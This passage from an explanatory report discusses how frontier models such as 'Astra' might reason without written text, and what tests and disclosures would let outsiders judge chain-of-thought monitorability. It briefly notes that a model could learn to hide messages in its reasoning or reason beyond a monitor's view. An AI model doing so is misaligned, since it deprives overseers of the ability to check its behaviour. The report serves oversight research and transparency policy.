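Looping is one way to improve a model's single passes. A time horizon measures the combined effect of training, size, depth and looping, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The public evidence on looping comes mostly from small open models. For Astra, the evidence is a report from one unnamed source, and Pachocki's statement limits how much depth looping could have added. Looping can be scaled further than filler, though. More filler stopped helping Claude Opus 4.5 after a few hundred tokens, while a developer can keep adding loops as long as training remains stable and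 the benefit justifies the extra computation.

Nobody has published a test that combines these routes in a frontier model. Filler might add little to a model that is already strong in a single pass, or it might multiply the effect of each pass. Outsiders can't test this on Astra because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode with reasoning switched off.

### What outsiders can check

Each way of testing for unwritten reasoning depends on access that outsiders often lack.

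| Test | Access needed | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning | A way to switch reasoning off | How hard a problem the model can solve without text | How the model solves it, or whether it can plan as well as it does maths |
| Base-model perplexity | The base model's probabilities | Roughly how single-pass ability should change across one developer's models | Which change in training or design caused the improvement |
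| Serial depth | The full architecture | The most steps the model could do in sequence without text | How many of those steps it uses |
| Monitorability tests | The raw reasoning | Whether a monitor catches particular kinds of behaviour | Whether it would catch kinds that nobody tested |

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the text from pressure to make it look good, and secondarily to prevent competitors from copying it. The policy also makes the text harder for outsiders to study. Even AISI, when it evaluated Astra, was missing as many as 80% of the reasoning summaries that the interface was supposed to return on long simulated hacking tasks. AISI also couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

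### What developers could publish

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that the industry develop and publish standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is. Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that the EU's code of practice turns such reporting from a request into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

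*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to their models' reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how much a monitor detects, and how much reading the reasoning improves detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses the full set.

None of those four indicators directly measures what a model can do without text, so a model could score well on them while its single-pass ability grew. To fill this gap, the draganover post calls for every frontier developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This relationship would be more useful than perplexity alone, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. It would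 also show when a new model did much better than expected from its perplexity, which would be a reason to ask about its architecture.

The depth figures that Redwood Research wants developers to publish measure unwritten reasoning less directly than a time horizon does, but they are available early enough for developers to choose another design. Redwood also asks companies to say whether they train shallow models on the outputs of much deeper ones. A shallow model might learn skills this way that it couldn't have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in its reasoning, and its depth figure wouldn't show this.

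Disclosure alone doesn't limit anything. OpenAI says it will not accept a loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its alignment training works in unfamiliar situations, but it hasn't said what the limit is. OpenAI has also proposed slowing AI development by capping perplexity. If single-pass ability follows perplexity, a cap would slow its growth too. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the general capabilities of open models at a fixed perplexity have improved about half as fast as those of the best open models, but is unsure whether the same would hold for closed models. Under a cap, developers would have to rely more on later training and on longer reasoning when answering. If that reasoning stayed in text, monitors would have more to read. But developers could also do it by looping, so a cap on perplexity would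 probably need a limit on depth as well.
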